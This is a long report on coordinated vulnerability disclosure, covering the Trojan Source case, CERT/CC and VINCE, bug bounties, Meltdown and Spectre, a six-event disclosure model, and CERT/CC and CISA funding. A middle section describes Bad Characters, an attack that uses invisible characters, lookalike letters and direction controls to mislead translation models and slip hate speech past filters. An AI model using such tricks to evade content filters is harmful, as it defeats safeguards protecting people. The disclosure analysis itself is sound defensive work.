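| Open-source projects | GCC (compiler) and Emacs (editor) | GCC added a warning later; Emacs highlights suspicious uses |
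| Open-source project | LLVM (compiler system) | Added checks to a separate code-checking tool, not the compiler |
| Open-source project | Node.js (runs JavaScript) | Did not consider it a bug |
| Open-source project | Python (language) | Might deal with it in a future version |

Firms did well on repositories and editors, but open-source projects did better on languages and compilers. Rust, GCC and LLVM all acted, while the firms behind Java, Go and C# made no commitment. The sample is small, and a company can't really be counted as a single respondent. Microsoft, for example, fixed its Visual Studio Code editor, but its C# team made no promise.

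Some of the refusals had sensible reasons. Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that the report was "not about a bug in Java as such" and that it didn't make tools for reviewing code. Node.js runs code without compiling it in advance, so a false alarm could stop a program already in use, and the project recommended scanning tools instead. In GitHub's search, 98.8% of the suspicious files were false alarms, such as badly formed text in a right-to-left language. Boucher expects false alarms to become rarer as programming tools stop inserting the characters incorrectly, and thinks compilers should warn about the characters regardless.

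Julia, a language used in scientific computing, was not on the confidential list. Its developers learned of the flaw when it was made public and, without a coordinator having to contact them, banned the dangerous use of the characters, as the researchers had recommended.

### What CERT/CC added

Before CERT/CC joined, answering vendors' questions had been a full-time job for several weeks, even with only 13 recipients. VINCE replaced a growing number of email threads and web forms with one discussion, where the researchers could also post their demonstrations. Some vendors had already asked for a shared place to coordinate their fixes. According to Boucher and Anderson, having a CERT/CC case also made the report more credible, and the help was free.

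Thirteen recipients, including CERT/CC itself, opted in to VINCE, so about a third of the 19 vendors stayed out. It isn't clear how many fixes CERT/CC prompted, because neither account separates them from patches already under way when it got involved. The evidence for CERT/CC's value in this case is mainly that it saved the researchers time.

MITRE, the organisation that sponsors the CVE programme, assigned the flaw's CVE IDs, although CERT/CC might have been expected to do so. The researchers had hoped that a vendor with authority to issue IDs would assign them, but none did. Boucher suspects that companies don't want their name attached to a flaw in everybody's products. The researchers went to MITRE 39 days after CERT/CC had accepted the case. MITRE issued two IDs the same day, apparently without judging whether the flaw was real, and vendors paid noticeably more attention once the messages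 included them. CERT/CC can also assign IDs, and Boucher doesn't explain why it didn't do so here.

Open-source projects also needed separate handling. GCC, for example, had no advertised way to receive a confidential report. Boucher recommends approaching such projects through companies like Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system and employs people who work on these projects. Those employees can prepare a patch in private and release it on the agreed day. On 18 October, 14 days before publication, the researchers notified a mailing list that reached the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list allows embargoes of no more than 14 days.

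CERT/CC could not change Oracle's mind about Java, and it could not protect the researchers from the academic consequences of keeping to the release date agreed with vendors. On that date, their paper was under anonymous review at a leading security conference. One of the conference chairs had given permission to publish, but the reviewers rejected the paper five days after the release. They listed the publicity among their reasons because it had revealed who wrote the paper. Another conference later accepted it.

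### The bounty problem

The researchers' main complaint about CERT/CC is that companies typically don't pay bounties for flaws reported through it. Boucher knows of no major company whose bounty programme would. A finder who wants to be paid therefore has a reason to report to each bounty programme separately and tell CERT/CC afterwards, or to keep the paying vendors out of the VINCE case until they have paid. Vendors without bounties then hear last and have less time to prepare a fix. The paying vendors may also be left vulnerable if their products contain other companies' unpatched software. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on the researchers' laboratory blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, calls this mismatch of incentives "potentially dangerous".

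The Trojan Source disclosure unintentionally followed the same order. The researchers reported to several bounty programmes before they discovered what CERT/CC could do, and so collected $11,232 that they might not have received if they had gone to CERT/CC first. Finders plausibly have an incentive to delay contacting CERT/CC, particularly since HackerOne's rules release a vendor from paying if the finder insists on coordinated disclosure against the programme's terms. We can't tell from a single case how often other finders delay on purpose.

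Boucher recommends that all bounty programmes accept coordinated disclosures, and ideally that they give extra attention to flaws shared by several organisations and reward people for reporting them through a channel such as CERT/CC. This would remove the reason to delay. It leaves open how much each company should pay for a flaw in nineteen companies' products, and each would presumably prefer the others to pay. Vendors might more readily promise at least that a finder who goes through CERT/CC won't lose a reward they would otherwise have given.

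### The same trick against language software

Trojan Source grew out of Bad Characters, an earlier attack by the Cambridge group on software that processes human language. Bad Characters uses invisible characters, lookalike letters and changes of text direction to alter a text without changing how it looks. The altered text can make a translation program produce the wrong sentence, or get hate speech past an automatic filter.

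The researchers told four suppliers of large language-processing systems about Bad Characters before publishing it. According to a later Light Blue Touchpaper post, *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, most of the development teams affected by Trojan Source took action, some after prodding. But when the researchers gave a talk on both cases in 2022, only Google had done anything about Bad Characters. They had since heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. According to the 2024 thesis, there were still "virtually no changes" more than two years after the reports, except at Google. Its translation service could by then withstand lookalike letters and invisible characters, but not the direction controls used in Trojan Source.

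Boucher suggests several reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Operating system developers expect to release urgent patches, but data scientists may not. The press also showed much less interest in Bad Characters. Inside a company, the security and machine-learning teams could each regard the flaw as the other's job.

The cost of retraining can't be the whole explanation, because one proposed defence, cleaning up the text before it reached the model, required no retraining. Uncertainty about who was responsible for fixing the flaw seems a better explanation. It had also slowed the response to Trojan Source, where language and editor teams could blame each other, but both of those teams were at least used to fixing security bugs.

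The comparison is less controlled than it looks, however, and four suppliers is a very small sample. The researchers also reported Bad Characters differently, by writing to contacts at the companies, because they didn't expect bounty programmes to treat a machine-learning flaw as in scope. Some of the gap may therefore come from how they reported the flaw rather than from reluctance peculiar to AI teams.

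### Other large disclosures

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews 15 publications about contacting large numbers of organisations. Five concern the disclosure of new flaws, including Trojan Source. The others describe attempts to warn the owners of machines that still had publicly known flaws.

The number of vendors grew most with KRACK, an attack published in 2017 on WPA2, the security standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. Its finders began with at least six vendors, and the total reached 84. The review's table attributes the increase to VINCE, but VINCE launched in 2020, so CERT/CC presumably handled KRACK with its older contact list and separate emails. The table also records that the finders delegated notification to CERT/CC and the vendors, which is consistent with this.

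If so, KRACK is evidence for the value of a coordinator's contacts and staff more than for a shared website. CERT/CC seems to have helped reach dozens of additional vendors for KRACK without VINCE, but added only about three for Trojan Source with it. The products probably explain the difference. So many companies make Wi-Fi equipment that a finder could hardly list them all, whereas two researchers could name most of the important compilers and editors themselves. The router flaw with thirty downstream vendors is closer to KRACK, so Trojan Source probably understates what a centre can add in such a case.

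The review's table doesn't mention CERT/CC in the other three disclosures. One concerned software that checks whether a network is entitled to announce a route on the internet. Of eight vendors, five released fixes, two did not and one stopped supporting its product. That is somewhat better than the nine commitments from 19 vendors for Trojan Source, but the route-checking products had clearer owners. The researchers who found TsuNAME, a flaw in the system that looks up website names, presented it at a meeting of specialists in that system and at three security events. In 2025, researchers who found more than four million vulnerable machines left most of the notification to national response teams and Shadowserver, a nonprofit that warns network owners about security problems. A profession with regular meetings or an established warning service may need a general coordination centre less.

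The review can't show how common any of these outcomes is, because Chen and van der Ham-de Vos chose publications that documented the process in detail and had made an impact, and did not try to find every case. Nearly all such accounts come from researchers who persisted until publication, since a finder who gave up when a bounty programme closed the report would be unlikely to write a paper about it.

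## Why late notification weakens a centre's warnings

On 3 January 2018, researchers published details of Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of almost every modern computer. The chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm had known about them for seven months. CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the researchers' websites, and said in its first vulnerability note that only a new processor would fully remove the problem. It withdrew that advice a day later.

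A processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker can time how quickly different parts of memory respond to work out what the processor had read, which might be a password or an encryption key. Meltdown exposes the operating system's memory, while Spectre makes other programs expose their own. The attacker must first run code on the machine, so CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) rates shared systems, such as cloud servers, as most at risk.

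### Who knew, and when

Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, wrote to the three chip designers on 1 June 2017. He left them to notify other affected companies and asked them not to share the information unnecessarily, according to The Verge's *是什么使得 Spectre 漏洞被整整隐藏了 7 个月才被爆出*. Project Zero normally waits 90 days before publishing, but it extended the embargo to 9 January 2018.

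Arm's chief marketing officer told the US Senate that within ten days the company had notified customers who design their own chips (Kim, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, 2018). Arm waited until January to tell customers who use its finished designs, because they would not have to write their own fixes. Intel told computer makers and cloud companies once it had fixes for them to test. The companies had in effect built their own coordination arrangements for the occasion. Microsoft later described these to Congress in a letter, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), as conference calls, group meetings and private mailing lists.

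The embargo ended six days early. Linux runs on most cloud servers, and its developers work in public, so anyone could see them rushing through an unexplained change that slowed the system down. On 26 December, an AMD engineer wrote to the Linux developers' public mailing list to explain why AMD chips didn't need the change, and mentioned speculative memory references. The Register, a technology news site, put the clues together on 2 January. The next morning an independent researcher posted evidence of a working attack, and Google lifted the embargo that afternoon.

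Members of the US House of Representatives then asked seven of the companies whom they had told. None had informed CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's own emergency response team, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Intel (2018) confirmed in its letter that both teams had learned of the flaws from the public disclosure on 3 January. Intel had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the flaws leaked before it did so.

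At a Senate hearing on 11 July, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before Meltdown and Spectre became public. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* (2018) also quotes him as saying that some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had known beforehand. US-CERT's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (2018) says its parent centre became aware of the flaws on 3 January, so IBM's message seems not to have reached the people who write public warnings.

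Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the senators that the delay was "probably too long", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), he still judged the disclosure "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. He thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak.

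### The advice to replace the processor

In its first note on Meltdown and Spectre, CERT/CC wrote that "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware" and that software updates would only reduce the risk. A day later, according to VentureBeat's *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU* (2018), the note told users to install updates and no longer mentioned replacement. Intel's spokeswoman pointed out the change to VentureBeat but said the new version's mention of "some application updates" was inaccurate. In a later email, she wrote that operating system and firmware patches reduced the risk from all three variants.

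The original advice was technically correct. Manion told the Senate six months later that fully resolving most of the flaws would require newly designed hardware. But people couldn't follow the advice because there were few if any unaffected processors to buy. Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, estimated that manufacturers might keep making vulnerable designs for up to 30 years, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*.

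Will Dormann, a CERT/CC analyst who helped write the note, blamed the lack of warning. He told The Verge that with earlier notice "we would have been able to produce a more accurate document". He and his colleagues spent the following week testing patches and revising the note in public. His explanation is plausible, because CERT/CC normally shows vendors a draft one to two weeks before publication, and Intel objected to this note within a day of seeing it. Intel also had a commercial interest in the correction, since a demand for replacement processors could have been ruinous. CERT/CC said it revised the note because its understanding had improved as it tested the fixes and talked to vendors.

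The note has since reached revision 231. It now suggests that organisations buying new systems consider how long the flaws will persist in available hardware. This is close to the original point, but buyers can act on it.

### How a shorter notice period weakens a warning

Suppose CERT/CC hears about the router flaw 15 days before publication instead of 45. The coordinators still have to find a security contact at each of the thirty manufacturers. They will probably reach the well-known ones first, and the others may learn of the flaw from the news.

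The manufacturers that the coordinators do reach have less time to reproduce the flaw and to write and test a fix. Some will still be investigating on publication day and can't say which of their products are affected, so the note lists those manufacturers' status as "unknown". The coordinators would also have to circulate a draft almost at once to give manufacturers their usual time to comment, and that draft might recommend a setting that nobody has tried on most of the routers. When the note comes out, attackers learn where to look before many router owners have a fix to install.

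Attackers won't always take advantage of a delay. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found published attack code for only 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, about 4%. But where such code existed, the median time to its publication was two days. A manufacturer that needs another month could be far too late for one of these flaws.

Some invented figures show how much the notice period could matter. Assume that vendors finish fixes at a constant rate, with half done within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. The share ready after *t* days is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/30). The last column assumes that the centre spends the first week finding the vendors.

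| Notice before publication | Vendors ready if told at once | Vendors ready if told after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 29% | 17% |
| 45 days | 65% | 58% |
| 90 days | 88% | 85% |

If thirty manufacturers were told at once, about nine would be ready after 15 days and 19 after 45. The week spent searching matters more when notice is short. It lowers the share ready from 29% to 17% with 15 days' notice, and from 65% to 58% with 45. Real vendors don't work at a constant rate. Few can test a fix in two days, and many finish just before a deadline, so the true figure for 15 days could be lower than 29%.

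### Did more notice help in practice?

Late notice explains only some of what went wrong in January 2018. Makers of antivirus software were caught unprepared, and their products blocked many of the important patches. But Intel's own updates made some computers unstable, even though Intel had known about the flaws since June 2017. One of Microsoft's first fixes for older versions of Windows let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed some of these faults on a lack of lead time and the difficulty of changing how processors and operating systems work together.

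The "unknown" entries in CERT/CC's Meltdown and Spectre note are also weak evidence. The note lists 46 vendors, of which 36 are "affected", three "not affected" and seven "unknown". The seven include Acer, Toshiba and HP Inc. Their entries date from 5 January 2018, so CERT/CC never settled them, though it was still revising the note in 2022. None of the 46 vendors, including Intel, supplied a statement.

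CERT/CC gave vendors far more time for the Mac file-name flaw. It notified Apple, Apache Commons, the Dart project and Deno's developers between 143 and 180 days before publication, yet most vendors on the list still had the status "unknown" when the note came out. The Meltdown list had years to fill up after publication, so the two can't be compared directly. But the Mac case shows that months of notice don't guarantee an answer. Wide news coverage of a flaw probably gets a vendor's attention more reliably than a coordinator's message about a file-name flaw.

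Variant 4, a new form of Spectre that companies announced together on 21 May 2018, is a closer comparison. This time Arm gave affected customers about a month's warning, and its chief architect flew to Washington to brief the Department of Homeland Security before publication. Thune noted that several companies had told the government more than a month ahead. CERT/CC issued a note on the new variants (WeLiveSecurity, 2018). By then the companies were familiar with this kind of flaw and Congress was watching them, so earlier notice alone can't explain any improvement. But the change shows that telling the government earlier was practical.

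### A model of disclosure as six events

A few prominent cases can't show whether disclosure generally goes well. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky*, proposed a way to measure it, based on the order in which six things happen:

1. The vendor learns of the flaw.
2. The vendor has a fix ready.
3. Users have installed the fix.
4. The public learns of the flaw.
5. Someone publishes an exploit.
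6. Attackers use the flaw.

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* models six events, which could happen in 720 orders. A vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist, which leaves 120. The model also assumes that if the public learns of a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor finds out immediately afterwards, and that if someone publishes an exploit for a secret flaw, the public finds out immediately. The paper lists the 70 orders that remain, which it calls possible histories.

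The order in the list above is the best because it satisfies all 12 preferences in the model about which event should come before another, such as a fix being ready before the public learns of the flaw. In the worst order, which satisfies none of them, attackers use the flaw first, then someone publishes an exploit, and the vendor learns of the flaw only after the public does.

A vendor that learns of a flaw from the news has missed the chance to know about it, fix it or get the fix installed before publication. Under the model, the history can then satisfy at most nine of the 12 preferences, even if everything afterwards goes perfectly.

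### Separating skill from luck

A good outcome might just be luck, so the model uses a baseline in which every possible next event is equally likely at each stage. CERT/CC prefers this to treating all 70 histories as equally likely, because each event in a real case depends on what has already happened.

For a fix to be ready before the public learns of a flaw, the vendor must learn of the flaw before anyone publishes it or an exploit. If these three events are equally likely to come first, the chance of this is 1/3. The vendor must then finish the fix before either kind of publication, which also has a 1/3 chance. The chance of both is 1/9, or about 11%. Attacks can happen in the meantime without affecting this calculation. If users must also install the fix before publication, the chance falls to 1/27, or about 4%.

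CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* then compares the observed success rate with the rate expected from luck:

skill = (observed rate − luck rate) / (1 − luck rate)

A score of 1 means that the desired order always occurred, 0 means that it occurred as often as it would by chance, and a negative score means that it occurred less often than that. By chance alone, a vendor would learn of 75% of flaws before attackers used them. If it learned of 70% in time, it would score (0.70 − 0.75) / 0.25, or −0.2.

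CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the formula to 2,694 vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew in 2,610 cases, and before any known attack in 2,655. The formula gives scores of 0.965 and 0.977 for these results. CERT/CC reports slightly higher overall scores, 0.969 and 0.986, which match the plain success rates, so it may have left out the adjustment for luck. Microsoft did far better than the baseline on both sets of scores.

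"Skill" may not be the right word. CERT/CC uses it for everything that moves the results away from the baseline, including attackers' lack of interest. In a larger set of 73,474 vulnerabilities from 2013 to 2019, an exploit appeared before the flaw was public in 1,186 cases, which gives a score of 0.968. But a vulnerability that never had an exploit counts as a success. If about 4% had one, as in the study by Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the exploit would have come first in almost four in ten of those roughly 3,100 vulnerabilities, and the score for that group would be only about 0.2. This rough calculation combines two sets of data, but it suggests that much of the apparent skill comes from how rarely anyone publishes an exploit.

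The model also has no event for a coordination centre learning of a flaw. From Intel's point of view, Meltdown and Spectre went fairly well, because it knew seven months ahead and had some fixes ready before publication. CERT/CC's lack of notice would affect the results only if someone scored each downstream vendor separately, since some of them first heard of the flaws on publication day. CERT/CC acknowledges the related problem that the model treats installing fixes as a single event, even though it happens gradually across many machines.

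### The case for telling fewer people

Intel defended the secrecy in its letter to Congress. It had told only companies that could help develop, test or deliver fixes. It argued that telling the operators of power stations or hospitals would have made a leak more likely without producing a fix any sooner. It had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws, and it considered the risk to most industrial control systems low because they don't usually run unfamiliar code.

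This is a reasonable argument about who can write a fix, but it doesn't address who will have to explain the flaw to everyone else. CERT/CC could not have redesigned an Intel processor. With a week's notice, though, it could have learned that there was no replacement to recommend.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of parties who know. Suppose each party independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak among *n* parties is then 1 − 0.99^*n*. That would be 12% for the 13 parties first told about Trojan Source and 57% for the 84 vendors eventually involved in KRACK. The 1% is invented, and the real figure would vary a great deal between, say, a chip designer and a volunteer project that develops in public.

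CERT/CC has had leaks too. In March 2003, someone using the name "hack4life" posted several of its unpublished drafts to Full Disclosure, a public mailing list about security flaws, and another draft followed in June. CERT/CC had shared the drafts with vendors in confidence, so the source might have been any recipient or anyone who had broken into a recipient's email. Vendors that had expected more time had to respond at once.

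Manion told the Senate that in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, and that he was comfortable with that balance. If a few means fewer than ten, the rate is less than one case in a thousand, much lower than the illustration implies. But most of those cases would have involved few vendors, and the count leaves out leaks that nobody noticed.

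Secrecy also probably protected Meltdown and Spectre less well than Intel believed. The clues came from work on the fixes, which Linux's developers had to do in public. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had also found a flaw independently and reported it to Intel in early December. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size, whoever knew about it. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes the same weakness more generally. Telling fewer people about a flaw doesn't stop some vendors from publishing a fix before the others are ready, or stop attackers from comparing old and new versions of a program to find what a supposedly silent update has changed.

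### Does publication make vendors hurry?

Another defence of short notice is that vendors work faster once a flaw is public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also took longer to patch vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not disclosed. They may hurry when they know CERT/CC will publish on a set date, but CERT/CC also tends to choose more serious flaws, which vendors would fix sooner anyway.

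Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that vendors finish fixes two and a half times as fast from publication day, so that half of the remaining vendors finish every 12 days instead of every 30. If the centre publishes on day 15, about 88% of vendors have a fix by day 45. If the flaw stays secret until day 45, only 65% do.

Attackers would have known about the flaw for 30 of those days, which weakens the argument for publishing early. Averaged over all vendors, including those ready in time, a product would be publicly known to be vulnerable, with no fix available, for about 12 days if the centre publishes on day 15 and about six if it publishes on day 45. The better date depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw. If they do, the extra month of secrecy mostly protects them, but otherwise publishing early reveals the flaw to them while most vendors are still working on a fix.

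The study's data come from the early 2000s, and vendors have since changed how they release updates. Several organisations adopted shorter disclosure windows in 2026, when AI was making flaws quicker to find. But a deadline only makes a vendor hurry if the vendor knows about it, and late notification removes the private period in which it could have had that effect.

### Telling the centre early and vendors in stages

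Vendors can notify a centre early without notifying every other vendor at the same time. Manion described three rounds of notification. The first goes to the vendors who made the faulty part and can fix it, which for Meltdown and Spectre meant the chip designers. The second goes to downstream vendors who must adapt or pass on the fix, such as Microsoft and Apple. In rare cases, a third goes to large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure.

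The leak illustration shows how much staging could reduce the risk of a leak. The table assumes that each party's 1% risk builds up evenly over the embargo, so a party that knows about the flaw for half as long is about half as likely to leak it.

| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 13 parties for the whole embargo | 12% |
| The same 13 and a coordination centre | 13% |
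| 84 parties for the whole embargo | 57% |
| 84 parties for an embargo half as long | 34% |
| 13 parties for the whole embargo and 71 more for the last quarter | 27% |

Including the centre from the start raises the risk by only about one percentage point. Waiting until the last quarter of the embargo to tell the other 71 vendors more than halves the risk, compared with telling everyone at once. In a six-month embargo, that quarter lasts about 45 days, long enough for 65% of those vendors to finish under the earlier assumptions. Before then, the centre can look for contacts and test its advice.

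Staging makes the process less fair, however. A coordinator may withhold notice from a vendor that won't keep to the embargo, which Manion called a difficult choice. This came up over KRACK, when OpenBSD, a free operating system, released its fix before the agreed date. KRACK's finder decided to notify the project later in future, which could leave OpenBSD's users among the last to get a fix.

Vendors in later rounds also depend on the first group to judge correctly who is affected. Kocher recalled that some companies were kept informed about Spectre while others were "left in the dark". Shortly after the hearing, two committee chairmen, Thune and Representative Greg Walden, raised the same concern in a letter to CERT/CC, which had itself received no notice. In the letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*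 (2018), they wrote that companies that must test patches extensively need timely notice.

Early notice to a centre with government ties is also difficult because a government may be both a vendor's customer and its regulator, and companies that sell worldwide may not want to favour one country. Microsoft has a programme that tells qualifying governments about vulnerabilities five days before publication. It would not have given them advance notice of Meltdown and Spectre, which became public six days before the planned date. Manion suggested a more formal network of national coordinators, or an independent body outside any one government. He did not believe a single global centre could handle nearly every case involving many vendors.

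## Who pays for coordination centres and who staffs them

The US government funds CERT/CC, which helped in the Trojan Source case for free. A centre can use early notice only if it has staff free to act on it. The permanent bodies Manion proposed would also need paid staff.

### Why vendors don't pay for it

Suppose, using invented figures, that coordinating the router flaw takes $60,000 of staff time. An orderly release saves each of the thirty manufacturers $5,000 in support calls and lost sales, and saves router owners $3 million in losses from break-ins. The manufacturers save $150,000 in total, so they would all benefit from splitting the cost at $2,000 each. But a manufacturer that refuses to pay still benefits if the others pay, because the coordinators can't exclude it without exposing its customers. No manufacturer saves enough to justify paying the full $60,000 alone.

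A trade association could collect subscriptions, but it would probably still fund too little. The manufacturers as a group would turn down any case that cost more than $150,000, although router owners stand to gain twenty times that. The owners are unlikely to pay the rest, because most have never heard of the flaw and people don't notice when a break-in has been prevented.

A centre could charge for its services instead. Charging reporters would push some of them to publish on their own. Selling early notice to subscribers would give paying companies a head start over everyone else and create a conflict of interest.

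CVE IDs have the same problem. Companies build scanners and alerts on them, while the Department of Homeland Security pays for the numbering programme, which the nonprofit MITRE runs under contract to CISA, an agency of the department. MITRE told Virginia Business that the programme anchors a security market worth more than $37 billion. CISA calls CVE data a public good that must stay free.

Companies contribute where the work benefits them directly. More than 460 organisations, many of them vendors, can assign vulnerability IDs, but no vendor volunteered to assign one to Trojan Source, which affected everybody's products.

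### CERT/CC's two sponsors

CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which is federally funded and works for the government under long contracts. The SEI belongs to Carnegie Mellon, so CERT/CC's analysts are university employees. The Air Force administers the contract, according to the SEI's *Work with Us*, and an agreement with the Defense Department sets the institute's mission and scope.

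The Defense Department renews the contract every five years. The figures in the table come from Taft's *Software Engineering Institute Contract Renewed* (2010), Lynch's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*, and the Pentagon notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*.

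| Year of award | Stated value over five years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $584 million | $117 million |
| 2015 | $1.73 billion | $346 million |
| 2020 | up to $2.7 billion | $540 million |
| 2025 | up to $1.5 billion | $300 million |

The contract maximum fell by 44% between 2020 and 2025, but the institute's income may not have fallen, because the government does not have to order the full amount. According to the 2025 notice, the Pentagon committed only $416,000 at the time of the award. It did not open the contract, which runs until 30 June 2030, to competitors.

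These figures cover the whole institute, which also does research on software engineering and artificial intelligence, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* explains. They don't show what CERT/CC costs, and CERT/CC doesn't appear to publish a budget, a headcount or a yearly number of cases. As a plausible example, a team of 20 coordinators at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, less than 2% of the SEI's yearly maximum under the current contract.

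Manion told the Senate of tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. Even 20,000 would average about 670 a year, or two or three each working day. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), Householder, Wassermann and colleagues thank 31 people by name for contributing to 29 years of this work. The list is surely incomplete, but it suggests a small team.

CERT/CC's other sponsor is CISA. In July 2026, the CERT/CC website for vulnerability notes still displayed the words "Sponsored by CISA", without giving an amount. Having two sponsors gives CERT/CC some protection if one loses interest, but less against general cuts to federal spending, because Congress funds both.

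### What the work requires

Coordinators need enough technical knowledge to follow a flaw through products they have never seen. The Mac file-name case, for example, required them to understand Apple's file system and several unrelated programs.

Much of a coordinator's work is persuasion. Householder and colleagues describe inexperienced vendors who seem to pass through something like the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance, while coordinators repeat arguments that are decades old. Some of these vendors are skilled in safety engineering or regulatory compliance but know little about internet security. The coordinator has to explain the flaw to the vendor's engineers, and later to the public.

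Coordinators also have to judge how far their advice should go. In 2004, CERT/CC caused controversy by suggesting that people switch browsers because of a flaw in the most popular one. Householder and colleagues ask what would happen if CERT/CC now told people to drive a different car or use a different bank. An analyst who gives advice like that needs to be right and to have an employer who will withstand the vendor's complaints.

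Bean lists more routine tasks for the analysts on CISA's cases. They ask the researcher to check the vendor's patch where possible. They also draft the advisory, have the researcher and vendor review it, and submit the CVE record. This is close to project management, but harder because none of the participants works for the analyst.

New staff can learn the procedure fairly quickly, but they probably need years to build contacts and credibility. The 2017 guide has a section headed "Beware Analyst Burnout".

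### CISA takes over the platform

CISA sponsored VINCE while CERT/CC hosted it. That arrangement ended for CISA's own cases on 17 September 2026 with the launch of VINCE-NT, which CISA sponsors, manages and hosts, according to French. Poireault reports that CISA's disclosure team took ownership of the system and expects it to work better with the agency's internal tools. CISA also expects fuller statistics on its cases, which it could use to publish a yearly caseload.

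What happened to CERT/CC is less clear. CISA's announcement covered reports made to CISA and the cases then active on VINCE. It did not close CERT/CC, and moving sponsorship of a website doesn't necessarily mean CISA has stopped paying CERT/CC's analysts.

CERT/CC still appears to accept new cases, because the page carrying its November note on the Mac file-name flaw still has a link for reporting a vulnerability. The note itself shows only that CERT/CC was still publishing in November, since that case began before the launch.

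CERT/CC also maintains its disclosure guide and a method for deciding which vulnerabilities to deal with first, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It lists the Vultron Protocol among its projects. The Defense Department contract could support such research even if CISA took over all the casework, but the researchers would then lose their daily contact with cases.

Bringing the platform in-house removes one dependence on a contractor, but it ties the service more closely to CISA's own budget and staffing. The homeland security shutdown lasted from 14 February to 30 April 2026, so a case opened on the first day would have reached CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline a month before the shutdown ended. CISA can keep essential staff at work in a shutdown, but a university whose contract is already funded may find it easier to carry on.

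### CISA's staff and the 2027 budget

CISA had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, by June 2025, according to Geller's *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) describes a further significant fall in staffing in the six months to the end of March 2026.

In April 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to give CISA $2.49 billion for the 2027 financial year. The Congressional Research Service calculates that this is $386 million, or 13.4%, below the 2025 level. But it is $109 million more than the administration had requested for 2026.

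Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) gives the proposed cut to CISA's budget as about $700 million in programmes, or about $360 million after transfers and other adjustments. The second figure probably refers to CISA's operating account, which would fall from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association. A $69 million cut in procurement and a $43 million rise in research bring the net cut to $386 million. The extra research money is for work on weapons of mass destruction that another office used to do, so it wouldn't support the coordination of software vulnerabilities.

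The proposal would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865 employees, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Of those positions, 301 were already vacant. Vulnerability management, threat hunting and capacity building share a part of the budget that would lose $15.2 million. That is about 4% of the total reduction, so vulnerability work does not seem to be a main target. Other cuts could still affect coordinators. For instance, CISA would close its international affairs team, even though many vendors are abroad.

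By the end of March, CISA had fewer staff than the proposed budget would pay for, so the administration could cut hundreds of positions from the budget while the agency recruited. In June, CISA was preparing to expand hiring, as DiMolfetta reported in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that he planned to rebuild parts of CISA, according to GovCIO's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. By September, the agency was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

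These totals don't show how many people coordinate vulnerabilities, and new recruits won't immediately replace experienced staff. On 23 October, five weeks after VINCE-NT's launch, it was reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik was leaving CISA after nearly six years. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, she helped oversee the agency's efforts to track software flaws. By then CISA had also taken on new work, including Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-related reports. APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) describes it as an addition to VINCE.

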